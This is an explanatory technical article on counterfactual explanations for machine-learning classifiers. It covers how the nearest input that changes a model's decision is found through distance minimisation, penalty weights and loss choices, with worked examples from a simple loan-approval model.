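# Counterfactual explanations found by minimising distance to the original input

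## What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how the facts of a case would have had to differ for an automated classifier to reach another result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, gave the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone with an annual income of £30,000. The explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. It changes one fact about the applicant and does not describe how the bank's software works. Programs often find such explanations by optimisation, leaving the classifier unchanged and searching for the input nearest to the original that receives the wanted result.

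### Classifiers, scores and boundaries

A classifier takes a case described by a list of values, its features, and assigns it to a class. Developers train the classifier by adjusting its internal weights until its outputs fit a set of examples. After training, the weights no longer change, so the classifier is a fixed mathematical function that always gives the same output for the same input. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) point out in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* that one could in principle write this function out as a table, with a row for every possible input and its class, although for most classifiers the table would be far too long. A counterfactual explanation compares two rows of that table, and the comparison doesn't depend on how the table was produced or whether it is a good one.

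Most classifiers compute a score, often a probability, and then assign a class based on whether the score reaches a threshold. Many models with two classes compute an unbounded number, the logit z, and turn it into a probability p with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, large positive logits to probabilities near 1, and large negative logits to probabilities near 0.

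Take a lender whose model has two features, income and debt. Both are standardised, so that 0 is the average and one unit is one standard deviation. The logit is

z = 0.6·income − 0.8·debt − 1.2

and the lender approves a loan when z is at least 0, which is the same as a probability of at least 0.5 for the class "approve". An applicant with average income and a debt one standard deviation above average sits at the point (0, 1). The logit there is 0 − 0.8 − 1.2 = −2, the probability is about 0.12, and the lender refuses.

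The inputs at which the decision switches form the decision boundary. Here it is the straight line 0.6·income − 0.8·debt = 1.2, because the logit is a weighted sum. A neural network's boundary can bend, double back or split into separate pieces.

The gradient is the list of rates at which an output changes as each feature changes. The gradient of the lender's logit is (0.6, −0.8) everywhere, so an extra unit of income always adds 0.6 to the logit and an extra unit of debt always subtracts 0.8. The gradient of the probability points in the same direction but varies in size, because the sigmoid curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. At the applicant's position it is roughly (0.06, −0.08). Training typically uses gradients too, but those measure how the output changes with the model's weights, which stay fixed when we change the features to find a counterfactual.

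In the lender's case, the model's class is the same as the lender's decision, but the two can differ. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) describes a lender that estimates the probability of default and then combines it with costs and benefits, so it may lend to a risky applicant at a high interest rate. A counterfactual explanation also works for such a system, provided that the function under study covers every step from the features to the decision.

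### The form of the explanation

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation by a two-part template. The first part is that the model gave this score because certain features had these values. The second part, the counterfactual itself, is that the score would have been y′ if those features had had other values and all the rest had stayed the same. The original input, x, is the case to be explained. The target output, y′, is the score or class sought. The counterfactual, x′, is the altered input, and it is valid if the unchanged model gives it the target output.

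We can find a valid counterfactual for the refused applicant by trial and error. Raising income by three standard deviations and leaving debt alone gives 1.8 − 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is still a refusal. Raising income by two standard deviations and lowering debt to the average gives 1.2 − 0 − 1.2 = 0, which is just enough for approval. The point (2, 0) is therefore a counterfactual for (0, 1), and it gives the explanation "If your income had been two standard deviations higher and your debt one standard deviation lower, the lender would have approved the loan."

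That sentence is a claim only about the lender's model. Fernández-Loría and colleagues call it causal in a narrow sense, and note that it is much easier to establish than causes in nature, because anyone with access to the system can change the input and watch the output. The claim does not establish whether a rise in income would make someone a better borrower. Wachter and colleagues make the same point with human beliefs. Someone may trust an acquaintance because the acquaintance is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust, because without it there would be no trust, but this does not support astrology.

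A counterfactual also makes a claim about only a single point. In *Could Counterfactuals Explain Algorithmic Decisions Without Opening the Black Box?*, an interview about the 2017 paper, Mittelstadt, Wachter and colleagues (2018) imagined an applicant who learns that an income of £35,000 would have secured the loan and concludes that any higher income would too. With a complicated model, that conclusion can be wrong. The same applicant might be refused above £40,000 because of a change of tax bracket. In the lender's model more income never hurts, but this does not follow from the counterfactual.

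### How it differs from importance weights and local models

A more familiar kind of explanation, produced by popular methods such as SHAP and LIME, gives each feature a weight for its contribution to the prediction. A common way to calculate a weight is to replace the feature with a default value and measure how much the output changes. If the default is the average, replacing the refused applicant's debt moves the logit from −2 to −1.2. Replacing income changes nothing because it is already average, so debt gets all the importance.

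An applicant who acted on that list would clear the excess debt, reapply, and be refused again, because −1.2 is still below 0. Income has a weight of zero, yet it can reverse the decision on its own if it rises far enough (to about 3.3). Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue more generally that a feature with a large weight may make no difference to the decision, and that a feature with little weight may affect it. In their example, income and loan amount come out as the two most important features in a credit refusal. The applicant still doesn't know whether changing one of them would be enough, whether both would have to change, or whether even changing both would be insufficient. They add, fairly, that these methods weren't designed to explain decisions. The weights describe what went into the score, and a counterfactual is of little use to someone who wants to know that.

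LIME obtains its weights by fitting a simple model, such as a straight line, to the classifier's behaviour around the case in question. This would work perfectly for the lender's logit, which is already linear. For curved functions, the result depends on how wide a neighbourhood the line covers, which someone has to choose. Wachter and colleagues drew a wavy score curve over one feature and fitted lines to it around the same point, over ranges of different widths. Some lines rose and others fell. They supposed that a person wanted a score of −10 or lower. The line that fitted the curve most closely at the person's own position predicted that score at a feature value of −2.5, where the true score was 91.5. Another line predicted it near 0.9, which was a local peak of the curve. Two more implied that no score but 0 was possible. The counterfactual answer was a feature value of 2.15, where the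 true score was low enough.

They chose that curve to make the difficulty visible, so it doesn't show how often local models are misleading in practice. But the difficulty has a general cause. A local model extrapolates from the neighbourhood of the original input, whereas a valid counterfactual is an input on which someone has run the classifier.

### The closest possible world

Philosophers use "counterfactual" for conditionals such as "if I had struck this match, it would have lit". The speaker did not strike the match, so there is no event to check the sentence against, and it is not obvious what could make it true. The account relevant here uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. On this account, the sentence is true if the match lights in the worlds where the speaker strikes it and that are otherwise most like ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's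 *Counterfactuals* (2019) notes that people usually credit David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker with this idea, although a version was in print by 1964.

According to Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, "If A were true, C would be true" holds when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. (It also holds, trivially, when A is impossible.) Closeness means overall similarity, which balances all the likenesses and differences between two worlds. Lewis declined to say in general how to balance them, and held that some vagueness would and should remain.

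Lewis's account carries over directly to classifiers, with inputs in place of worlds, the original input in place of the actual world, and distance between inputs in place of similarity. Lewis left vague how to balance different kinds of similarity, but a program has to calculate distance as a number, so the programmer must choose that balance. Lewis also starts with a supposed change and asks what would follow, while someone explaining a refusal starts with approval and looks for a change to the input that would produce it.

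Lewis also allowed for ties, in which several worlds are equally close, and these occur in classifiers too. Ignatiev and colleagues use a toy classifier with three yes-or-no features that gives class 1 when the first two are both 1 or when the third is 1. The input (1, 0, 0) gets class 0, and flipping either the second or the third feature alone changes the class. These two alternatives are equally near when distance is the number of features changed, so the full closest-world explanation is "if the second or the third had been 1". A search that returns one nearest point gives only one of the two alternatives. The full explanation requires finding every nearest point, which Ignatiev and colleagues warn is computationally demanding and may be infeasible when the set of possible inputs is infinite.

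Lewis also did not assume that there is always a closest world, because there might be an endless series of closer and closer ones. In the lending example, the rule for approval is z ≥ 0, which includes the boundary, so some approved point is nearest to the applicant. If the rule were z > 0, every approved point would have another approved point slightly nearer, and there would be no nearest one. In practice, a program stops at a point that is close enough.

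### From removing words to changing values

In machine learning, the idea was first developed for text. Martens and Provost (2013), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, used data from a firm that kept advertisements off objectionable web pages to study why a classifier labelled a given page "adult". They defined an explanation as a set of words such that removing all of them from the page changes its class, but removing only some of them does not. One page was no longer classified as adult after six words were removed, including "welcome" and "enter". Many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age, which would explain those two words.

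A list of weights would not have been an adequate explanation. The vocabulary had 73,730 words, and Martens and Provost needed a fixed list of more than 2,000 of the most heavily weighted words to cover even half of the test pages. A typical explanation for a single page had about a dozen words.

Researchers disagree about how far this anticipates the later work. Wachter and colleagues described it as the work closest to their own proposal, but thought it was tied to documents and hard to extend to continuous quantities, or even to adding words. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, including Provost, call that view mistaken. They see removing a word as one way of removing evidence, and say the same can be done with other data by replacing the actual value with a default. If a bank flags a card payment made abroad, for instance, one can substitute the cardholder's home country and see whether the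 flag disappears.

The extension works, but for a narrower range of decisions, as the lender's model shows. Replacing the applicant's income, debt or both with the average never raises the logit above −1.2. There is no evidence to remove, because the model also refuses the average applicant. Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge that their approach generally suits decisions that depart from the system's default, and refusal is this lender's default. Explaining the refusal requires letting the features take values better than average. The priority claim therefore seems right about the general form, a change of input that reverses the decision. The 2017 paper added a search over feature values of any size, with a distance measure to determine which changes are small.

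Wachter and colleagues, writing in the context of European data-protection law, set three aims for explanations given to a person affected by a decision. An explanation should help the person understand why the decision was made. It should also give them grounds to contest the decision. For example, an applicant who learns that a low income led to the refusal can check whether the lender had the right figure. Finally, it should show what to change to get a better result next time, assuming that the model stays the same. In the interview, Mittelstadt phrased this third aim as a question: "I am here; what is the minimum I need to do to get there?"

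The refused applicant has infinitely many valid counterfactuals, since every point on the approval side of the line counts, even an absurd one with an income fifty standard deviations above the average. Wachter and colleagues prefer the counterfactual that changes the original values as little as possible.

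## The objective: the nearest input that reaches the target

Picking the valid counterfactual that changes the original values least is a constrained optimisation problem. Write f for the function that computes the model's score and d for a function that measures the distance between two inputs. The problem is then to

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to f(x′) = y′.

The equation after "subject to" is the constraint. Any input that satisfies it is feasible, which here means it is a valid counterfactual. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, state the problem in almost the same way and say this formulation is still very popular in practice. They call d a cost because they are considering someone who wants to carry out the change. They also warn that most existing methods return a feasible input without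 guaranteeing that it is the nearest one.

### Solving the lender's case exactly

The lender's model is simple enough that we can find the nearest input that reaches the target without a search. We use straight-line (Euclidean) distance and a target logit of 0, the lowest that gets an approval. The applicant at (0, 1) has a logit of −2, so the change has to raise the logit by 2.

For a given length, the change that raises the logit most points along the gradient, (0.6, −0.8). The gradient has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so each unit of movement along it adds 1 to the logit. The shortest change that adds 2 is therefore 2 × (0.6, −0.8) = (1.2, −1.6), which has length 2. This change moves the applicant to (1.2, −0.6), where the logit is 0.72 + 0.48 − 1.2 = 0.

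Geometrically, this is a projection, in which we drop a perpendicular from the applicant's position to the boundary line. The point (2, 0), found earlier by trial and error, is also valid but lies about 2.24 units from the applicant. The nearest counterfactual requires less extra income and a larger cut in debt, because debt has the larger weight in the model.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, give the general formula. If the score is a weighted sum f(x) = w·x + b and the target score is s, the nearest counterfactual under Euclidean distance comes from the change

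(s − f(x)) · w / ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights. The division makes the answer independent of the scale of the logit. If the lender doubled both weights and the constant, the applicant's logit would be −4, but the boundary would stay where it was and the formula would again give (1.2, −1.6).

### From a constraint to a penalty

A neural network's boundary has no such formula, so a program has to search. Wachter and colleagues built the objective for that search out of the one that developers already use for training. Training solves

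arg min over w of ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i) + ρ(w),

where "arg min" means the value that makes the expression smallest. Here x_i is a training example, y_i is its label, ℓ is a loss that grows as the output departs from the label, and ρ is a regulariser, a term that typically discourages large weights. The counterfactual objective is

arg min over x′ of max over λ of λ(f_w(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

This search resembles training, except that it varies the input and holds the weights fixed. The target takes the place of the label, and the distance takes the place of the regulariser. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) makes the parallel explicit by writing the general objective as a prediction loss plus a regulariser on x′, which in the 2017 version was distance. But training fits many examples at once and can tolerate errors on some of them, whereas a counterfactual search has a single target, and an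 input that only comes close to it is not a counterfactual. Maximising over λ is meant to rule out such misses.

For each candidate x′, the inner maximum is the largest value the expression can take as λ varies. The failed attempt at (3, 1), which raised only income, has a logit of −0.2. The squared miss is 0.04, so λ = 1,000 adds 40 to the distance, λ = 1,000,000 adds 40,000, and there is no upper limit. At (1.2, −0.6) the miss is 0, so no λ adds anything to the distance of 2. The inner maximum is thus infinite for every input that misses the target and equal to the distance for every input that hits it. Minimising over x′ then selects the nearest input that hits the target, which is the solution of the constrained problem. Farina (2025) points out in *Lagrangian duality*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that the same argument works for any constrained problem with a multiplier for each constraint.

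### Swapping the minimum and the maximum

No program can evaluate the expression as written, because the inner maximum is infinite almost everywhere. Wachter and colleagues instead solve for x′ at one value of λ, raise λ, and solve again, which puts the minimum over x′ on the inside and the maximum over λ on the outside. This swapped version can give a smaller value than the constrained problem, but Farina proves that it can never give a larger one, whatever the functions are (this is called weak duality).

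In a made-up example, the score depends on one feature, and the original input is 0. The score is 0 until the feature reaches 0.8, then rises linearly to 1 at a feature value of 1.2 and stays there. The score reaches the target of 0.5 when the feature is 1, so the nearest input that reaches the target is at a distance of 1 from the original.

Suppose first that the penalty is λ times the miss, without the square, and that λ may be positive or negative. This is the ordinary Lagrangian of optimisation theory. The expression equals −0.5λ at the original input and 0.5λ + 1.2 at 1.2. The average of the two is 0.6 for every λ, so the smaller is never above 0.6. The swapped version therefore yields 0.6 where the correct answer is 1, and no choice of λ closes the gap. Rockafellar notes that such a gap is usual unless the functions are convex, meaning roughly that their graphs curve only upwards.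 He showed that adding quadratic terms, similar to penalties, removes it.

The 2017 objective squares the difference between the model's output and the target, which closes the gap in the example only in the limit of large λ. When λ is below about 4, the minimum stays at 0 and the output misses the target. With λ = 10 the minimum is at 0.992, and it approaches 1 as λ grows.

That good behaviour depends on finding the true minimum at every λ, which a program may fail to do when the score isn't convex. The example's score is flat around the original input, so a small move adds distance without reducing the miss. The original input is therefore a local minimum for every λ. A program that starts there and follows the gradient never moves, even though a counterfactual exists one unit away. The lender's logit is linear, so it creates no such local minima.

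### Which score to aim for

Wachter and colleagues tried their objective on a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades, scaled so that the average was 0, and they set the target to exactly 0. Two of the five students they list had above-average predicted scores, 0.17 and 0.54, so the counterfactuals for those two show what would have lowered the prediction. An exact target score can be higher or lower than the original, since the objective does not require an improvement.

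For a classifier, the obvious target is the threshold. *ACE* (2025), which presents a search method for models that are resource-intensive to query, sets the target at a score of 0.5, equivalent to a logit of 0. If the score is continuous, no approved input is nearer than the nearest input at the threshold. This is because any straight path from a refused applicant to an input above the threshold must cross it, and under the usual distances the crossing point is nearer than the end of the path.

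The drawback is that the counterfactual then lies on the edge of approval, where rounding a figure the wrong way brings back the refusal. A higher target probability leaves some margin but requires a larger change. If the lender's applicant aims for a probability of 0.9, the logit has to reach about 2.2, and the change grows from 2 units to 4.2, with income rising by 2.5 standard deviations and debt falling by 3.4. That answer is worse for someone who wants to know where the decision switches, but it may be better for someone who intends to reapply.

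The target can also be a class instead of a score. Artelt and colleagues name the wanted class in the constraint. *PACE* (2026), a method that searches among inputs permitted by domain rules, requires only that the class differ from the original one. These conditions are the same when there are two classes, but with more, an input can meet the weaker condition without reaching the wanted class. Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2026), in *GradCFA*, used a dataset with seven classes of body weight, from underweight to level 3 obesity. Someone whom the model puts at level 1 obesity would satisfy the weaker condition by moving to level 2, which is more severe. Sanderson and colleagues therefore have the user specify the class. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) describes a rule that automatically selects the class with the highest score after the current one.

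### Choosing the prediction loss

A class label is of little use to a gradient search because it stays constant until the input crosses the boundary, then jumps. The search therefore needs a loss on the score or the logit. One option is the squared error used in 2017, which later papers have often replaced. The options differ most in how they treat an input that has already crossed the boundary.

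The table applies five of them to the lender's model. The middle columns give the loss at different logits, starting with the applicant's own logit of −2. The last column gives the length of the change that minimises λ times the loss plus the Euclidean distance, with λ = 100.

| Prediction loss | Logit −2 | Logit 0 | Logit 1 | Logit 2 | Length of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on the probability, target 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.9 |
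| Squared error on the probability, target 1 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 4.5 |
| Squared error on the logit, target 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Hinge on the logit | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Cross-entropy, target "approve" | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 6.6 |

Squared error measured from the threshold penalises overshooting, so an approved input with a logit of 2 has the same loss as the refused applicant at −2. The absolute error in *ACE*, |f(x′) − 0.5|, is also symmetrical. This does little harm when the goal is the nearest input that reaches the target, since overshooting also adds distance, but it would penalise a comfortably approved input if there were other reasons to prefer one. Both searches in the table that aim for the threshold stop slightly short of it (the second at 1.995 units), so their results are still refusals and λ has to be raised.

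The choice between probability and logit matters more for applicants far from the boundary. At a logit of −10, where the sigmoid is nearly flat, the squared error on the probability has a gradient of less than 0.0001, too small to outweigh the distance term unless λ is very large. The squared error on the logit has a gradient of 20 at the same point.

Aiming the squared error at a probability of 1 creates the opposite problem, because the loss keeps falling after the search crosses the boundary. The applicant needs to move 2 units, but the search moves them 4.5, or 6.9 if λ is raised to 10,000. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) made this objection in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, which introduced DiCE, a widely used method that returns several counterfactuals at once. A valid counterfactual only has to be on the right side of the threshold,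 and pushing its score towards 0 or 1 encourages large changes that a person would find harder to make.

They used a hinge loss instead:

max(0, 1 − z · logit(f(x′))),

where z is 1 if the wanted class is 1 and −1 if it is 0. (This z is a sign, not the lender's logit.) The loss falls in a straight line as the logit moves the right way and reaches 0 at a logit of 1, which is a probability of about 0.73. Beyond that point it is flat, so only the distance term matters and the search has no reason to go further. The applicant moves 3 units, one more than necessary, and gets a margin in return. The formula has to use the logit. If one put a probability in its place, the loss for class 1 would reach 0 only at a probability of 1, and the old problem would return. *Restoring Feasibility in Power Grid Optimization* (2025) adopts the hinge for the same reason, in a system that adjusts an unworkable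 pattern of electricity demand until a classifier accepts it.

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the wanted class. *Counterfactual Training* calls it a conventional choice, and it extends easily to many classes. But it never reaches 0, and it overshoots the most of the five. Sanderson and colleagues offer users both, and recommend cross-entropy when the counterfactual should closely resemble the wanted class in its probability.

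Sanderson and colleagues compared methods on 690 credit applications. The average probability of the wanted class was 0.56 for counterfactuals from the 2017 method, 0.64 for DiCE and 0.78 for GradCFA. The 2017 method also stayed much closer to the original inputs, with an average distance of 0.03 against 0.15 for GradCFA. The loss function alone can't account for these differences, because GradCFA's objective also has terms for sparsity, plausibility and diversity. Sanderson and colleagues measure validity by the probability, treating higher as better, so a point just past the boundary scores lower than one deep inside the class, although the model assigns both to that class.

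### When no input reaches the target

No input can reach some targets. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 1, and a model that averages the votes of three decision trees can output only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so it never outputs 0.5. Limits on the features can also make a class unreachable. If the lender's applicant can raise income to at most one standard deviation above average and cut debt to at most half a standard deviation below average, the highest possible logit is 0.6 + 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.2.

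The constrained problem then has no solution, and by the convention in *Lagrange Duality* its optimal value is +∞. The min-max expression gives the same value, since every input misses the target and so every inner maximum is infinite. With a fixed λ, however, a program still returns a point. In the lender's case, a large λ leads to the corner (1, −0.5), which is as near to approval as the limits allow but is still a refusal. Presenting that point as a counterfactual would misrepresent the model, so the program has to run the classifier on its result before anyone relies on it.

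A failed check doesn't prove that the target is unreachable. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not reach the wanted class because the objective isn't convex, and they stop it after at most 5,000 steps. If the search gets stuck in a local minimum, the failure looks the same as if no input could reach the target.

*A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* reverses the problem by capping the distance and raising the score. The search operates on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent its inputs. Each step increases the logit of the target class, and if the step leaves a ball of fixed radius around the original embedding, the program projects the point back onto the ball. The search stops when the class changes or it runs out of steps. For the lender's applicant, a radius of 1.5 would allow a logit of −0.5 at best, so the search would end without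 a counterfactual. This method is useful for checking whether a change of class lies nearby, but it isn't designed to find the nearest one.

### Distance as a prior probability

Many programs keep λ fixed and solve the penalised problem once. Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, gives three reasons for this. The constrained problem is often hard to solve, an exact target may be unreachable, and a fixed λ has a natural meaning as the rate at which one trades closeness to the target for closeness to the original input. Kinjo then shows that the fixed-λ solution also has a probabilistic interpretation.

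Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes the candidates before one takes the evidence into account. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence to get a posterior distribution. Generalised Bayes uses exp(−η × loss) in place of the likelihood, where the number η sets how strongly the loss counts, and the result is called a Gibbs posterior. For candidate counterfactuals, Kinjo chooses a prior proportional to exp(−d(x, x′)), which falls off with distance from the original input. Multiplying the two gives a posterior proportional to

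exp(−[η · ℓ(f(x′), y′) + d(x, x′)]).

This is largest where the bracket is smallest. If η equals λ, the bracket is the penalised objective, so the fixed-weight solution is the most probable point of the posterior.

In the lender's case, with squared error on the logit, squared Euclidean distance and a weight of 1, the posterior is a normal distribution centred on (0.6, 0.2), halfway between the applicant and the boundary. The logit there is −1, so the most probable "counterfactual" is still a refusal. The standard deviation is 0.5 perpendicular to the boundary and about 0.7 parallel to it, because moving parallel to the boundary changes only the distance, not the loss. A single point would not have shown this difference.

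Given the whole distribution, one can also choose a point by other rules. Kinjo tests the average of the distribution and a risk-averse rule, which picks the candidate with the lowest average loss in the worst 10% of outcomes, assuming that a person carries out the change with some random error. In a simulation with two features, the inputs that reached the target formed a curved region, and the average fell outside it. Its loss was 3.65, compared with 0.43 for an estimate of the most probable point.

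The risk-averse rule worked as intended on real data, monthly Google searches in Japan related to the manga *One Piece*. With ten features, its choices stayed within the success range after a random error 76% of the time, against 46% for the most probable point, but they were 65% further from the original input. In the two-feature simulation, minimising the penalised objective directly gave a point that was nearer, had a lower loss and withstood errors slightly more often than the rule's choice (48.5% against 46.5%).

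Kinjo presents the equivalence as a theoretical justification for minimising distance. It places the usual solution among several that one could draw from the same distribution, but it gives no reason to prefer one distance to another. The proof works for any distance that yields a proper prior. Squared Euclidean distance gives a normal distribution, and a sum of absolute differences gives a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails. Kinjo says that the user specifies the prior and that it doesn't describe how the data arose. The theorem therefore doesn't help a lender decide whether a standard deviation of debt should count the same as a standard deviation of income.

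The spread of the posterior depends on that choice too. In Kinjo's ten-feature simulation, three features had no effect on the outcome, yet the posterior moved each of them by 0.77 to 0.81 on average. A normal prior of the width Kinjo used would by itself move them by 0.80 on average.

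## Raising the penalty weight until the target is met

Wachter and colleagues use one sentence to describe the loop of solving for x′ and raising λ, so the programmer must choose the starting value, the rate of increase and the tolerance. The full loop has four steps.

1. Choose a small λ, a tolerance and a factor such as 10. Take the original input as the current point.
2. Minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) over x′, starting from the current point.
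3. Run the model on the result. If |f(x′) − y′| is within the tolerance, stop and return x′.
4. Otherwise, multiply λ by the factor and go back to step 2, with the result as the new current point.

When λ is small, the distance term dominates, so the first solution lies close to the original input. Each later solution is usually close to the one before it, so the search in step 2 has a good starting point and often needs only a few moves.

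### The loop on the lender's applicant

Take the applicant at (0, 1) again, with squared error on the logit, a target of 0 and squared Euclidean distance. The best direction is still along the gradient, so the only unknown is the length t of the change. Each unit of movement adds 1 to the logit, which starts at −2, so the objective is λ(2 − t)² + t². Its derivative is zero at t = 2λ/(1 + λ). For any linear score, the same calculation gives the change

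λmw / (1 + λ‖w‖²),

where m is the gap between the target and the original score. For the applicant, m is 2 and ‖w‖ is 1.

The remaining logit is −2/(1 + λ). It is −1 at λ = 1, −0.2 at λ = 9 and −0.02 at λ = 99, and it never reaches 0. With a tolerance of 0.05, any λ of 39 or more meets the target. A program that starts at λ = 1 and multiplies λ by 10 each time stops at its third solution, where λ is 100 and the applicant has moved to about (1.188, −0.584).

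That point passes the test in step 3, but its logit is −0.0198, so the lender would refuse it. The tolerance accepts logits on either side of the threshold, and this search always approaches from the refusal side. One fix is to aim slightly past the threshold; with a target logit of 0.1, the solution crosses 0 when λ reaches 20. Another is to check the predicted class in step 3 instead, but with a target of exactly 0 the loop would never stop.

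### What the convergence theorem requires

Optimisation theorists call this loop the quadratic penalty method. Nocedal and Wright (2006) prove the main theorem about it in *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of their textbook *Numerical Optimization*. If every solution is an exact global minimiser of the penalised objective and λ grows without limit, then any point to which the solutions converge is a global solution of the constrained problem. In a counterfactual search, a global solution is the nearest input that receives the target.

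The proof is short. Let d* be the distance to the nearest counterfactual. That counterfactual has no miss, so the penalised objective there equals d* for every λ. The minimiser at a given λ can't do worse, so

λ · (miss)² + distance ≤ d*.

So no solution found as λ rises is further from the original input than the nearest counterfactual. The squared miss is also at most d*/λ, which shrinks to 0 as λ grows. In the lender's case the squared distance d* is 4, so at λ = 99 the miss is at most about 0.2, and the actual miss is about 0.02.

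The proof's condition is hard to meet. The lender's objective has only one minimum, so any competent search finds it, but a neural network's objective may have many. Nocedal and Wright concede that this kind of convergence is not attainable in general. Goyens and Grapiglia (2026), in *Complexity of quadratic penalty methods with adaptive accuracy under a PL condition*, call the classical result "of little practical value" because programs generally can't find global minimisers and very large weights make the minimisation difficult.

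If each solution is only approximately stationary, meaning that the slope of the penalised objective there is nearly zero, then keeping the miss within ε may require a weight proportional to 1/ε² without further assumptions. A weight proportional to 1/ε is enough under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which says, roughly, that near the inputs that hit the target, the slope of the squared miss can't fall to zero while a miss remains. A linear logit meets this condition, and in the lender's case the weight grows at this slower rate, with λ equal to about 2/ε.

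Even at the worse rate, where cutting the tolerance to a tenth could require a weight a hundred times larger, the loop needs only two more rounds if each one multiplies the weight by 10. A bigger limitation is that the 1/ε² bound assumes a starting point that already misses the target by no more than about 0.7ε. A refused applicant is much further from the target, so the bound doesn't apply to a search that starts from the original input.

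### Losses that reach the boundary at a finite weight

With squared error, the solution never quite reaches the target because the penalty's slope falls to zero there. Close to the boundary, a further small step barely reduces the penalty but still adds to the distance. A hinge loss keeps the same slope up to its corner. If the corner is at the threshold, the loss is max(0, −logit), and the lender's objective is λ(2 − t) + t² up to the boundary. The best t is λ/2 until λ reaches 4, and for any larger λ the solution stays exactly on the boundary. The hinge that Mothilal and colleagues used has its corner at a logit of 1, so the solution reaches that point at λ = 6 and stays there.

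Nocedal and Wright call such penalties exact. They state that, for a penalty on the absolute size of the miss, the constrained solution is a local minimum of the penalised objective once the weight exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier. With a single constraint, the multiplier is the rate at which the minimum distance grows as the target moves away. The squared distance from the applicant to a target logit s is (s + 2)², which grows at a rate of 4 when s is 0, so the threshold is 4.

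The result also depends on the distance function. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the features. With this distance, a small first cut of size u in the applicant's debt adds u to the distance and takes 3.2λu off the squared-error penalty. Until λ exceeds 1/3.2, or 0.3125, the cut doesn't lower the sum of the two, so the best point is the original input. Above that value, only debt changes, and the logit at the best point is −0.625/λ.

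The table gives the logit at the solution for the three combinations. The hinge has its corner at 0.

| λ | Squared error, squared Euclidean distance | Hinge, squared Euclidean distance | Squared error, L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.6 | −1.875 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.625 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.156 |
| 9 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.069 |
| 99 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.006 |

The hinge penalty is exact, but its slope jumps at the corner, so a gradient search with a constant step size moves back and forth across the boundary without settling. The program has to shorten its steps as the search proceeds.

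### When raising λ does nothing

Suppose another applicant starts at a logit of −10, and the program uses squared error on the probability, a target of 0.5 and L1 distance. The sigmoid is so flat there that a small cut of u in debt reduces the squared error by only about 0.000036u. The cut therefore doesn't lower the total loss until λ passes about 27,500. If the program starts at λ = 1 and multiplies it by 10 each time, its first five searches return the original input. With a limit of 10,000 on λ, it would report that no counterfactual exists.

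Moving all the way to the boundary lowers the objective at a much smaller λ. It takes a debt cut of 12.5 standard deviations and removes a squared error of about 0.25, so from a λ of about 50 a point near the boundary has a lower objective than the original input. For every λ between 50 and 27,500, the global minimum is near the boundary, but a gradient search that starts at the original input stays there. The theorem's condition fails throughout that range. Running the search for longer would not help, but measuring the error on the logit would, because debt then starts to move at λ = 0.0625.

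A large enough λ meets the target in that example, but in others no λ does. Nocedal and Wright prove a second theorem for the realistic case in which each solution is only approximately stationary and the approximation improves each round. If the solutions converge to a point that misses the target, that point is stationary for the squared miss, so no small move from it reduces the miss to first order.

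For example, a score that depends on a single feature might rise to a local peak of 0.4, dip, and reach the target of 0.5 only much further out. A gradient search that starts below the peak moves towards it as λ rises. At the peak the slope of the score is zero, so a larger λ cannot push the search any further. A larger λ also makes the dip harder to cross, because it increases the penalty for the lower scores there. To reach the target, the search has to start again from a different point.

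Nocedal and Wright also warn that the minimisation may diverge at a small weight, because some objectives fall without limit when the penalty is weak. They recommend writing programs to detect this, raise the weight and perhaps return to the starting point. A counterfactual search can't fail this way, because neither the distance nor the squared difference between the model's output and the target can be negative.

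### When λ is too large too soon

The problem with starting at a very large λ and solving once is ill-conditioning, meaning that the objective curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. In the lender's case, with squared error on the logit and squared Euclidean distance, it curves 1 + λ times as sharply across the boundary as along it.

Suppose a search at λ = 99 starts from (2, 0), which is on the boundary but is not the boundary point nearest the applicant. That point, (1.2, −0.6), is one unit away along the line. Plain gradient descent moves by a multiple of the gradient, and the multiple has to stay below 0.01 or the search crosses back and forth over the boundary, landing farther from it each time. With a multiple of 0.005, each step closes 1% of the remaining distance along the line, so covering 99% of the distance takes about 460 steps. At λ = 9,999 the multiple has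 to be a hundred times smaller, and covering 99% takes about 46,000 steps. A program that stops after 1,000 steps has covered less than a tenth of the distance. It returns a point that very nearly meets the target but is about 2.2 units from the applicant, when the nearest point is 2 units away.

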